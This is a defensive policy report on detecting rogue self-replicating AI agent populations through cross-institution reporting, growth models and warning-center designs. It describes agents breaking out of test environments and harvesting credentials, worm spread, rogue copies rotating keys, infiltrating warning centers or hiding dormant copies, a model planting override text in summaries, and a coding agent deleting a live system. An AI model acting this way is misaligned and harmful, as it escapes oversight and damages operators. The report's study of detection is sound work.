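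The office may share reports with other government bodies at its discretion. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help states discover that they had received reports about the same model, but it would not by itself add the abuse complaints that cloud providers receive.

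CIRCIA has the strongest American requirement to combine reports. Under it, CISA must analyze incident reports together and review groups of related incidents that are jointly significant. Once the final rule takes effect, other federal agencies will have to forward any cyber incident report they receive to CISA within 24 hours. State offices won't have this duty, so CISA might not receive the reports that AI labs file with California and New York. Suspicious activity reports have their own secrecy rules and would probably stay with FinCEN and the investigators who can search its database.

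When an incident reported under NIS2 affects more than one EU country, the country that received the report must inform the other affected countries and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Every three months, each country also sends ENISA a summary of its incidents as anonymized totals. These could show a rise in some kind of attack, but not that two companies had reported the same address. The AI Office receives labs' reports separately, and neither the AI Act nor NIS2 specifically requires anyone to compare them with the NIS2 reports. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point, run by ENISA, for reports under several laws, including NIS2 and the GDPR, so that companies wouldn't have to file the same facts repeatedly. Each report would still go to the authority responsible for it.

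Congress could change the American rules. A draft bill from June 2026 would override state laws on AI development for three years and extend the 2015 sharing act through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Depending on its final wording, it could make sharing between companies more secure while suspending the state duties to report. Another federal bill would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits. It was among 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

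## How quickly the picture must come together

Whether a reporting deadline of 15 or 30 days is soon enough depends on how fast a rogue population grows while institutions are still working out what they have seen. If the population doubles at a steady rate, its size after a delay is:

N = N0 × 2^(D/T)

N0 is the number of copies at the start, D is the delay, and T is the time the population takes to double. Ten copies that double every three days become 80 after nine days.

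The Hugging Face case provides some real delays to use in the formula. OpenAI's agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's machines on July 11, 2026, and the two companies connected their evidence on July 20.

| Delay counted from | Days until July 20 | Growth if T is 3 days | Growth if T is 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 11, first commands at Hugging Face | 9 | 8-fold | 1.6-fold |
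| June 27, scanning alert at OpenAI | 23 | About 200-fold | 3-fold |
| May 26, first sighting of the message board | 55 | About 330,000-fold | 15-fold |

The table shows what the same delays would mean if OpenAI's agents had been multiplying. They were not, because the company had started them itself to take tests. The doubling times are only illustrative.

The formula is not believable at 330,000-fold growth. If one copy had grown to 330,000, each on a GPU rented for $24–48 a day, the population would owe $8–16 million in rent every day, and something would have stopped its growth long before then.

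### What limits growth

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, adapt an equation that ecologists use for animal populations. Agents join the population when existing ones start new copies or recruit AI systems that are already running. Agents drop out when they use up their compute budget, lose access to a machine or get shut down. If the agents work independently, the equation implies a doubling time of:

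T = τ × ln 2 / (κq − μ)

Here τ is how long an attempt to add agents takes, q is its chance of success, κ is the average number of agents a success adds, and μ is the share of the population lost during one attempt. Suppose an attempt takes three days, works half the time and adds one agent when it succeeds. If the population loses 20% of its agents every three days, it doubles in about 7 days. At 40% it doubles in about 21 days, and at 50% it stops growing. A cloud provider's fraud team can therefore slow a rogue population by closing suspicious accounts, even if it doesn't know the population exists.

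Income also limits how fast agents that rent their machines can multiply. Suppose a copy pays $1.50 an hour for its GPU, and setting up another copy costs $250, including a fee for someone to pass the identity check. A copy that earns $3 an hour can save that much in about a week, but one that earns $2 an hour needs about three weeks.

Agents that break into machines pay no rent, but they need suitable hardware. In tests by Air and colleagues, the 27-billion-parameter model needed a data-center GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a 122-billion-parameter model needed two. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* notes that manufacturers have shipped millions of GPUs in the classes its worm used. But a population of agents can use only the machines it can reach and break into.

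Cooperation could make growth start suddenly. In a second version of Crawley and Tanaka's model, agents that work together succeed more often as their number rises, so a population below a certain size shrinks and one above it grows. In one example, a group of 16 agents succeeds in 10% of its attempts, but growth requires a 20% success rate, which takes about 463 agents. A lab that tested only 16 would see the population shrink and might wrongly conclude that the AI model was safe in any number.

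Crawley and Tanaka chose these numbers for illustration and do not claim to predict real populations. They assume that the supply of machines never runs out and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. Nobody has measured where the threshold lies, or whether current agents have one. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published data on hacking tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents.

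### Estimates of the doubling time

The shortest estimates come from laboratory tests of copying. Palisade's chain of three copies took 161 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. If every copy kept trying at that pace and succeeded a third of the time, the model's success rate in single-step tests, the population would double in a little over two hours. But a larger model's success rate fell from 19% on the first machine to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. At 6%, doubling would take about 11 hours. Both doubling times assume an endless supply of easy targets, so they are closer to upper limits on the speed of growth than to forecasts.

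The worm experiment was slower because the model had to make hundreds of calculations for each target. The worm took about five days to reach half of its 33-machine network, an average of one doubling every 30 hours. But the number of infected machines grew roughly linearly at first and then leveled off as the easy targets ran out, so each doubling took longer than the one before. The formula would overestimate this kind of growth.

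Real networks would probably slow the worm further. The test network had planted weaknesses and no antivirus software or active firewalls, and a shared pool of GPUs ran the model for all the copies. The researchers still expect defenders to have less time as models and hardware improve. Zhou and Freeman estimated that a population might take days to double on household devices, which are much weaker.

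*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario that branches off from the better-known *AI 2027*, forecasts that a first wave of rogue AIs will appear in mid-2026 and reach about 100,000 by November. If the wave began with one copy in July, the population would have to double about every 8 days. If it began with 1,000, the population would have to double about every three weeks. Growth then slows, reaching about a million rogue AIs in early 2027 and 1.7 million by the middle of the year. Nobody had publicly confirmed even one self-sustaining rogue population by October 2026, so the forecast was almost certainly too early.

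The table's doubling times of 3 and 14 days fall between the laboratory results and the slow growth of a population that has to save money for each new copy. The evidence doesn't justify a narrower range.

### Where the days go

The assembly delay consists of several smaller delays. Suppose a cloud provider's logs contain the first sign of a rogue population, and a bank holds the matching record:

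| Stage | What happens | Days (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Local detection | Someone at the cloud provider notices the sign | 3 |
| Triage | An analyst decides whether it deserves more work | 2 |
| Decision to share | A manager decides whether to tell the bank | 7 |
| Legal review | Lawyers check which records the bank may receive | 3 |
| Matching | The bank searches its own records | 1 |
| Joint judgment | The two staffs agree on what the records mean | 2 |
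| Warning | Other institutions learn what to look for | 1 |

The total includes the time it takes for the warning to arrive, even though someone has already recognized the common cause by then, because the copies keep spreading in the meantime. The total is 19 days, long enough for a population that doubles every three days to grow 81-fold.

If software did the matching and sent the warning instantly, the total would fall to 17 days and the growth to 51-fold. If the manager decided in one day instead of seven, with no other change, the total would be 13 days and the growth 20-fold. With a 14-day doubling time, it matters much less which step is made faster. The growth would be 2.6-fold with neither change, 2.3-fold with the faster software and 1.9-fold with the faster decision.

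Saving a day at any stage cuts the final population by 21% if the population doubles every three days, and by 5% if it doubles every 14. It therefore makes sense to shorten the stages where a day is easiest to save. Matching and warning already take little time in many schemes, so automating them would gain little. Speeding up a decision that waits a week for a meeting would cost almost no money.

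Managers have reasons to hesitate, though, and a faster warning system doesn't remove them. In the Rogue Replication Timeline, a cloud provider realizes that an advanced AI may be renting its servers. Reporting it would probably lead the authorities to confiscate the AI without compensation, so someone at the provider copies the model and sells access to it. The story is fiction, but a real provider would also lose a paying customer by reporting a rogue AI, and would gain little from warning a bank.

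### The Hugging Face delay, stage by stage

Local detection worked fairly well in June. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents gained administrator control of its copy of Artifactory on the evening of June 26. A security tool raised the scanning alert the next day. The delay began at triage, when staff investigated the alert and decided to let the test continue.

For its next fix, OpenAI quickly rebuilt Artifactory and brought the new copy online early on July 6. Less than two days later, agents reached the internet through it again, using a different flaw.

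Agents can do a lot before even a same-day response begins. On July 19, responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, took control of a machine running Artifactory and created an administrator account. One agent solved its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began.

Instant matching after that alert would have saved at most a day and a half of the 23 days since June 27. For a population that doubles every three days, that would have reduced growth from about 200-fold to about 140-fold. Stopping the test on June 27 would have saved far more time. Sharing the June alert with Hugging Face would not have helped by itself, because the July intrusion hadn't begun and Hugging Face had nothing to match it to.

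The delay from July 16 to July 19 was of a different kind. Hugging Face had investigated enough to announce the intrusion, but OpenAI had not yet searched the right records. Matching evidence requires records from both sides, so an institution that investigates quickly may still have to wait for a slower one.

### Ways to save days

The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends, as did the first commands at Hugging Face. An alert that arrives on Friday evening and waits until Monday morning is delayed by about two and a half days, long enough for a population that doubles every three days to grow by almost 80%. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. But OpenAI's on-call staff did look at the June 27 alert and made the wrong decision, which more weekend staff might not have prevented.

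OpenAI's newer rule addresses that problem: if responders can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also building a system that would end a test if nobody answers the alert. A cloud provider couldn't reasonably suspend a customer on those terms, but it could adopt a milder version. For example, if an analyst couldn't explain a suspicious account within a day, the provider would ask the customer's bank about it unless a manager objected.

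Such a rule works only if the question reaches someone who can answer it. OpenAI first wrote to Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data. Chatham House recommends that governments preparing for AI crises rely on existing technical networks and personal contacts, and set up emergency back-channels between decision-makers. The equivalent for a cloud provider and a bank is a named contact at each who has permission to answer a defined set of questions, with a deputy for weekends.

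Settling who has the authority to decide is as important as knowing whom to call. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* argues that the hard problem is institutional, starting with who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency. OpenAI has promised to settle in advance who may pause activity, isolate systems and notify affected companies. Lawyers can also do most of their work beforehand by approving a standard question and which records may be used to answer it. Bollinger and colleagues list structured data-sharing arrangements between infrastructure providers and independent monitors among their immediate priorities. They also concede that public information alone can't reveal a loss of control in real time, so volunteers searching the web can't replace these arrangements.

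Sharing evidence before being certain what it meant could have saved days in July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion commendably early but didn't include indicators. It isn't public when its staff found the hostname of OpenAI's server. If they already had it on July 17 and had asked OpenAI about it, the two companies could have made the link in six days instead of nine. A population that doubles every three days would grow 4-fold in six days and 8-fold in nine.

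AI can shorten the early stages. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and the model exposed the intrusion by combining several signals. The company's agents then reconstructed the attack in hours, which it says would usually take days, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident, to avoid refusals from commercial models and keep stolen credentials in-house. Relying on AI triage is risky, however, because rogue agents that can plant false trails for a human investigator can also plant them for a model. AI triage also doesn't shorten later delays, such as the week in which a manager decides whether to call the bank.

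Joint exercises can reveal such delays before a real incident. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a "robot insurgency". RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* says that participants wanted governments to agree in advance on escalation thresholds and communication channels. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes a sequence of eight criteria for such a threshold and tests them against real incidents. It stresses that escalation must come early enough for countries to contain the problem together.

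These exercises and criteria mostly concern what leaders should do once a crisis has reached them. The assembly delay comes earlier, when the evidence is still a complaint at an abuse desk and a fraud alert at a bank. To test that stage, organizers should start an exercise with those two records, tell no participant that they are connected, and time each step.

### The case for going more slowly

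Institutions that move faster raise more false alarms because they have less time to check. If a cloud sends a bank 100 hasty questions a month and each takes two hours to answer, the bank needs more than one full-time employee to reply. If nearly all the questions concern honest customers, the bank will probably start to answer them late or not at all. Early suspicions also do harm when someone treats them as findings, as the Illinois fusion center did in the water pump case.

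The best reply is that asking a question requires less certainty than suspending a customer. A cloud provider can ask just a few early questions a week and save its relevant logs immediately, which harms nobody. Saving records is also urgent. If an AI lab deletes its records after 30 days, a 23-day delay leaves only a week to request them.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes a similar distinction for catastrophic incidents. He favors automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt stock trading, for accidents in which AI systems interact in unexpected ways. For an AI that deliberately resists control, he favors escalating in authorized steps, with verification as the response grows. He also acknowledges that some incidents could unfold faster than people can decide. His caution about escalation makes sense for measures such as shutting down a network,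 but it is a weak reason to delay a phone call about one account.

The second objection is that a fast response may tip off the agents. If one cloud suspends a few copies, the rest may notice that those copies have stopped answering and change their keys, cards and servers. OpenAI's agents found a new way out within two days of the July fix, although there is no evidence that they knew anyone had detected them. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart after defenders relax. The worm's designers note that surviving copies could break back into machines their owners had already cleaned.

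Investigators therefore sometimes have a reason to watch before they act. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) includes this choice, which it calls "surveillance vs. interdiction", among nine topics that an organization's incident policy should settle. The answer depends on the doubling time. Suppose a population has 100 copies and investigators have found 60% of them, but would find 90% if they watched for three more days:

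| Doubling time | Copies missed if they act now | Population after three days | Copies missed if they wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 40 | 800 | 80 |
| 3 days | 40 | 200 | 20 |
| 14 days | 40 | 116 | 12 |

Waiting leaves fewer surviving copies if the share that investigators miss shrinks faster than the population grows. But it also gives the agents three more days to do harm, and the table doesn't include that harm.

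The need for secrecy is a reason to delay action against the agents, but not to delay private sharing among the institutions that will have to act. Wider sharing raises the risk of a leak. Participants in RAND's exercises considered whether to keep threat intelligence within small trusted groups or offer it even to potential adversaries. A small group is usually enough for a first question about a suspicious account, because only the companies holding related records can answer it.

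Private sharing also lets several companies act at once. Suppose 800 cooperating agents are split equally among four clouds, and the population needs 463 to keep growing, as in Crawley and Tanaka's example. If one cloud suspends its 200 agents, the other 600 can replace them. If two clouds suspend theirs on the same morning, only 400 remain, and in the model they die out without any further action.

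## Designs for a shared warning center

Two cloud providers can suspend a rogue AI population's accounts on the same morning only if someone has told both of them about it. A standing warning center could tell them both, because it would have contacts, permissions and software ready before the first alert. Several bodies already exchange information about AI risks, but none is known to combine the records of cloud providers, payment firms, AI labs and CERTs. Bollinger and colleagues found in June 2026 that no single institution combines network monitoring with financial intelligence to detect a loss of control.

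### Existing bodies and who belongs to them

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit through which leading AI developers cooperate on safety and security. As of June 2026, its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). In March 2025, the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers flaws in AI models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities such as autonomy. An agent that used a stolen API key would be covered, since it would have unauthorized access to a model. An agent that ran open weights on a rented GPU probably wouldn't be, unless a member reported it as evidence of what models can do.

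By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged details of security flaws, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and safety methods, according to its *Progress Update*. In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to share ways of detecting distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a web article that relays a Bloomberg report. Tracing distillation is useful practice for finding rogue agents, because people who copy a model on a large scale often spread their requests over many accounts.

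The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers threats to AI models, not suspicious cloud customers, even though its members Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the three largest clouds. None of the six members is mainly a payment firm. The Forum plans to try sharing information with outsiders, starting with other AI companies. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) also sees value in sharing across industries and calls for clearer protections for companies that do so.

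The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a broader body, an AI-ISAC led by DHS, to spread warnings about AI security threats among the industries that run essential services. Mittelsteadt and colleagues still called it "proposed" in 2026, and it is unclear whether the government intends to open it.

In July 2026, the White House announced a different arrangement, a coordination group for AI developers and providers of essential services. Members share software flaws that AI systems have found, to avoid duplicating work, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Officials didn't say which developers had joined. They want to protect banks, among other services, so payment firms may take part, but a list of software flaws would not help a bank recognize a rogue agent's account.

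DHS was to lead the AI-ISAC, but the June executive order behind the new group gave the work to the Treasury, the National Cyber Director's office, the Department of Defense and the NSA. CISA, the DHS agency that runs the automated sharing service, has also been missing from public discussion of the White House's AI task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' warnings that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report proposing that CISA take charge of protecting the AI industry. On November 12, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026).

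Government AI institutes, such as Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, mainly test models. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that in April 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could each complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion without human help. Such tests measure what rogue agents could do but can't establish whether any exist. A warning center should still call the institutes early about any strange agents, because the agents may come from the institutes' own tests. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) covers AISI tests where this was the case.

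The Loss of Control Observatory belongs to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank that found 698 scheming-related incidents in public posts. It depends on users to publish their conversations with AI, so it needs nothing from cloud providers or payment firms. Bollinger and colleagues cite it as showing that the method works at scale, but Tommy Shaffer Shane of the same think tank was their expert adviser, so the endorsement is not fully independent.

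OpenAI published its promised disclosure framework on September 16, 2026. Any employee can flag suspected misbehavior by a model, and reviewers assign each case to one of three tracks, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. OpenAI says it will publish a case within six business days if it is ready and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving other organizations will generally take longer, and these are the cases in which someone else is most likely to hold a matching record.

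OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports. In one incident, a model searched GitHub for exposed API keys and tried to use disposable email accounts. The earliest incident happened in October 2025, eleven months before the public heard of it. Thomas Larsen, a researcher who helped uncover the DseWiki case, had told Axios that OpenAI should have reported it "immediately". The framework should shorten such delays, but it covers only OpenAI's own models and gives a bank no way to ask about a customer.

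| Body | Do clouds take part? | Do payment firms take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Three members own large clouds but joined as AI developers | No |
| AI-ISAC | Not known to have opened | Not known to have opened |
| White House coordination group | Possibly | Possibly |
| Government AI institutes | Only as developers whose models they test | No |
| Loss of Control Observatory | No | No |
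| OpenAI's disclosure framework | No | No |

In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that labs moved quickly to contain their agents after the summer's incidents, but the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind. The gaps in the table are consistent with that. Better containment at a lab also doesn't affect agents that never ran there.

### An invented case for comparing designs

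A warning center could hold everyone's data, pass on indicators, or leave the data where they are and carry questions between members. To compare these designs, suppose a rogue population leaves four records:

| Day | Institution | Record | Details that others may hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cloud | A new customer rents eight GPUs and never pauses them | Server address, payment card |
| 3 | Payment firm | Six new accounts under six names turn out to share one phone | Card numbers, email addresses |
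| 4 | AI lab | Software flags a customer for trying to sign up to dozens of websites | Email address |
| 8 | CERT | An architecture firm reports that an intruder sent its files to an outside address | Server address |

The outside address belongs to the rented server. A card from one of the six accounts pays for that server, and the lab's customer registered with an email address from another of those accounts. These records link the CERT to the cloud, and then to the payment firm and the lab.

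The timing depends on how the members work. For example, software might compare records once a night, while a member might need two days to approve sharing a new customer detail with anyone else.

### A central office that holds everyone's data

In this design, all four institutions upload their records every night, and the office's software searches them for shared identifiers. The card links the cloud's records to the payment firm's on day 4, the email address links the lab's on day 5, and the server address links the CERT's report on day 9.

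The office also learns about accounts that nobody had flagged. If the other five cards pay for servers at two more clouds, its software can find those servers the same night. The office can start looking without a report of a break-in, so it could still connect the first three records if the architecture firm never noticed the theft.

Many of the connections would lead to ordinary card thieves, though, and staff would have to check them. Suppose the office's members have 50 million customers and the software flags one in 10,000 each month. Checking those 5,000 customers at two hours each would take about 60 full-time employees. If the office had ten, the case from day 5 might still be in the queue when the CERT's report arrived.

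The law is a more immediate obstacle. US clouds generally can't volunteer customer records to a government office, and EU privacy law would probably forbid sending complete customer lists to a private one. Privacy organizations have already described the Dutch banks' much narrower pool as mass surveillance. Their objection would be stronger here, because the office could see what people buy, which servers they rent and when they use AI, even though almost none of the 50 million customers would have any connection to a rogue agent.

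A single break-in at the office could expose all of those people. Thieves would have a reason to attempt one, and so would a rogue population that wanted to know which of its accounts had attracted attention. An intruder who could edit the records could delete the population's traces or attach them to an honest company. Even without an intruder, the office's software could flag innocent people, for example by merging the records of six family members because they share a phone.

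A central office is easier to defend if it collects only one narrow kind of data. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend studying a sensor network like CRISP, in which US power companies place sensors at the edge of their networks and a central team analyzes the traffic for signs of intruders. A similar network could reveal agents that attack many companies in the same way, but it would miss the cards and email addresses in this case.

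### A clearing house that passes on indicators

A clearing house passes a warning from one member to the others, as ISACs do, so it works only if a member decides to send one. In the example, the cloud, the payment firm and the lab each have a slightly odd customer, and none of them would normally share a customer's details for that reason.

The CERT has an actual crime to report. It approves a warning about the server address on day 10, and the cloud provider finds the address in its records on day 11. The provider looks at the account, becomes suspicious and releases the card number on day 13. The payment firm recognizes the card on day 14 and releases the other cards and the email addresses on day 16. On day 17, the lab finds its customer's details among them.

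That is eight days later than the central office. A population that doubles every three days would grow about sixfold in that time, and one that doubles every two weeks would grow by half. The delay comes mainly from three separate decisions to share, any of which could be a refusal. If the payment firm's lawyers refused to release the email addresses, the lab would never learn that its customer was part of the case. Members must also report each match to the clearing house, which can't see the connection otherwise.

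The best-developed proposal of this kind is the Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, proposed by Mittelsteadt and colleagues. They base it on the Global Signal Exchange, an international clearing house for signs of online fraud. The new exchange would collect and analyze warnings from AI companies, cloud providers and other companies that agents depend on, and coordinate action against rogue agents. They also propose a common format for alerts, so that companies can send and act on them more easily and quickly. A global exchange would be better suited to dealing with agents that cross borders and industries than today's separate national and industry centers.

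But Mittelsteadt and colleagues designed the exchange to detect agents that carry out cyberattacks. A population that paid for its servers and attacked nobody would be outside its main purpose. To handle the example, the exchange would also need payment firms, which the researchers do not name among its main sources.

A clearing house exposes far fewer customers than a central office, since only details from warnings leave a member's systems. But the customers it does expose face a greater risk of false accusation. If the CERT got one digit of the address wrong, 100 members might search for an innocent company's server, and some might block it. A correction would have to reach all 100, including those that had already copied the address into their own lists.

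A center that shares warnings among its members is easy to infiltrate. A rogue population could set up a small hosting company, persuade a person to act as its director and apply for membership. It could then read the warnings and abandon any account that appeared in them. It could also submit false warnings to get an honest company suspended or to make members waste time on useless searches.

### A federated scheme in which members answer questions

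In a federated scheme, each institution keeps its own records and answers questions from the others. A small coordinating office maintains the software and the rules but holds no customer data. Members can use private set intersection to find identifiers that appear in more than one member's records. They agree in advance which questions they will answer, so managers don't have to approve each reply.

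The CERT asks about the server address on the night of day 8, and the cloud provider replies the next morning that it has one matching account with a warning sign. The cloud provider asks about the card on the night of day 9, and the payment firm asks about the email addresses on the night of day 10. All four records are connected on day 11, two days later than with the central office.

The scheme can be faster if members leave their questions open. Suppose the cloud asks about the card on day 1 because the rental looks odd. The payment firm has no concerns about the card until it notices the shared phone on day 3, and its software answers the cloud that night. The firm then asks about the email addresses, which links the lab to the case on day 5, and the CERT's question completes the chain on day 9. This is as fast as the central office, but doesn't require pooling data on 50 million customers.

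This works only if the cloud provider finds the rental odd enough to ask about. A central office can connect two accounts that nobody suspects, but a federated scheme usually can't. A federated scheme also loses evidence when members delete their records. If the lab keeps its logs for 30 days and the first question arrives on day 40, the lab has nothing left to match, whereas a central office would still have its copy. Finally, each member knows only the answers to its own questions. Someone has to see the whole chain, so members would have to let the coordinating office record which cases are connected, even if it can't see the customers' names.

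Ordinary customers lose some privacy each time a member asks about them. If a cloud provider asks whether a bank has concerns about a card, a yes reveals something damaging about the cardholder, and the provider may treat it as proof. If members ask 1,000 questions a month and 2% produce a warning about an honest customer, 20 people a month would come under suspicion at one institution because of another's mistake.

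A leak would do less harm than one from a central office, but the log of questions would still show whom the members suspect. A rogue population that gained access could also check its own accounts by asking whether any member had concerns about each of its payment cards, then discard the cards that had raised concerns.

### How the designs compare

| | Central office | Clearing house | Federated scheme |
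|---|---|---|---|
| All four records connect | Day 9 | Day 17 | Day 11, or day 9 with open questions |
| What starts the search | Software, without any suspicion | A decision to warn | A question |
| Result if nobody reports a break-in | Three records connect on day 5 | Probably nothing | Three records connect on day 5 if the cloud asks |
| Customers exposed | All | Those named in warnings | Those whom members ask about |
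| Main route to a false accusation | Software merges unrelated people | A wrong warning spreads | Someone treats a match as proof |
| Worst leak | The whole database | Current warnings | The log of questions |
| Easiest infiltration | Corrupt the office's staff or software | Join and read warnings | Join and ask about one's own accounts |

These day counts depend on the assumptions. If members of the clearing house approved each release overnight, the chain would be complete on day 14 instead of day 17. If members of the federated scheme required a two-day review of every question, that scheme would take as long as the clearing house.

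The federated scheme looks best for customers' details because it is nearly as fast as the central office and exposes far fewer people. A clearing house is simpler and good enough for items that don't describe customers, such as stolen API keys or the file names of known malware. A center could run both, starting with the clearing house, since companies and their lawyers already know how one works. A full central office would be easier to justify if rogue populations turned out to be common and careful enough that no single institution ever became suspicious.

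### Arcadia's proposal for an international body

Companies might not trust a center run by a competitor with their suspicions, and foreign companies might not trust one run by an American or Chinese government office. Bollinger and colleagues, writing for the nonprofit Arcadia Impact, propose a federated international body that is independent of AI developers and of any one country. It would work mainly with public information and engage with AI companies, and government AI institutes would connect it to data that outsiders can't see. The researchers think philanthropists could pay for it now, without waiting for a treaty.

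The center's analysts would combine skills rarely found in one team, including AI research, open-source investigation and knowledge of where companies use agents. They would work partly from public technical records, such as certificate transparency logs, which list the certificates that websites use for encryption, and passive DNS records, which show the addresses a domain name has pointed to. If an agent put a website on its rented server, an analyst could use these records to trace the domain to the server and perhaps find other sites at the same address.

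In the four-record case, however, none of the records is public. The body might notice a website or some strange posts, but it would otherwise learn nothing until an institution decided to talk to it. Bollinger and colleagues see public information mainly as a way to notice anomalies and build the case for access to private records.

AI institutes may have less access to those records than the proposal needs. Their working relationships with labs let them test models, but a lab that opens an unreleased model to an institute hasn't agreed to share its customers' transcripts. The institutes have no comparable arrangement with banks. In the example, the body would need the cloud's and payment firm's records even more than the lab's, because they connect the other two. Structured agreements with cloud providers, which the researchers also recommend, would fill part of this gap.

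Funding is also a problem. Bollinger and colleagues consider sustained funding from outside the AI industry the most valuable structural step. Donors can start a project quickly, but their priorities change, and it would be hard to justify renewing a grant to a center that had found nothing in five years, even if there had been nothing to find. More money would be available from AI labs, but the center would then depend on companies whose agents it might have to report. Funding from a foundation with large holdings in AI companies would raise a milder form of the same concern.

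Cloud providers will share suspicions with a warning center only if it keeps them confidential, but outsiders can't trust an independent center without being able to check its work. Publishing its methods would help volunteers and researchers, though rogue agents could read them too. As a compromise, the center could publish past cases after a delay, along with how many alarms it raised and how many were false, and keep current indicators private.

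The last objection is dual use: the same work could serve a harmful purpose. A list of the traces that agents leave also shows what an agent should avoid, and a developer could even train a model not to leave them. Tools for linking accounts across companies would also help a government find a journalist who uses several names. The danger is greatest for an international body, because its members will disagree about what counts as a threat. A state that calls its critics extremists might ask the body to trace their servers on the pretext that an AI runs them.

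The proposal's scope could take time away from the search for rogue populations, because Bollinger and colleagues also want to monitor authorized agents that exceed their role. They cite a December 2025 case in which an Amazon Web Services coding agent, asked to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Such cases are more common than escapes, so a small staff could easily spend nearly all its time on them. But regular cases would also keep the analysts in practice and let donors see work being done.

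### Safeguards against misuse

The simplest protection for ordinary customers is to limit what members may ask. A rule could require two independent warning signs before a member asks about a named customer, and could allow answers only about that customer's account in question. The center would delete each unconfirmed suspicion after a fixed period, such as 90 days, unless someone supplied new evidence. An auditor from outside the member companies should be able to read the log of questions and publish how many were about honest customers.

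Limits on the number of questions stop some abuses better than others. A member allowed 20 questions a day would need about 1,370 years to test 10 million card numbers, so it couldn't reconstruct a bank's customer list. But a rogue population could check all 50 of its own accounts in three days. To prevent this, the center could require members to show an existing business record for every account they ask about, and have a person review any member whose questions repeatedly involve companies connected to it. Meeting new members in person and checking how long they have been in business would also make a front company more expensive to set up.

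Planted records can help find a leak. The center could give each member a different false indicator, such as the address of an unused server that the center controls. If someone connects to one of those servers, the center can start by investigating the member that received its address. If all the accounts named in a real warning vanish within an hour of its release, the center can start with the members that received the warning.

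A match should lead to an investigation, never directly to a suspension. Before closing an account, the member that holds it should check the original evidence itself and give the customer a chance to reply. If asking first could tip off other copies, the member should explain the suspension afterwards instead. Either way, the customer should be able to appeal to a person. An honest business could usually clear itself quickly, for example by having an owner explain on a video call what the servers do.

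The center would probably use AI to read some of its reports, and rogue agents could try to manipulate that AI. One incident OpenAI disclosed in September involved an unreleased model that wrote jailbreak-like instructions into summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore the developer's messages. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI found 27 such summaries. A rogue agent could put similar text in a complaint to an abuse desk or a file on a hacked server to get the center's model to dismiss the case. The center should keep the original records, use models from more than one developer, and have people recheck a random sample of the cases the AI closed.
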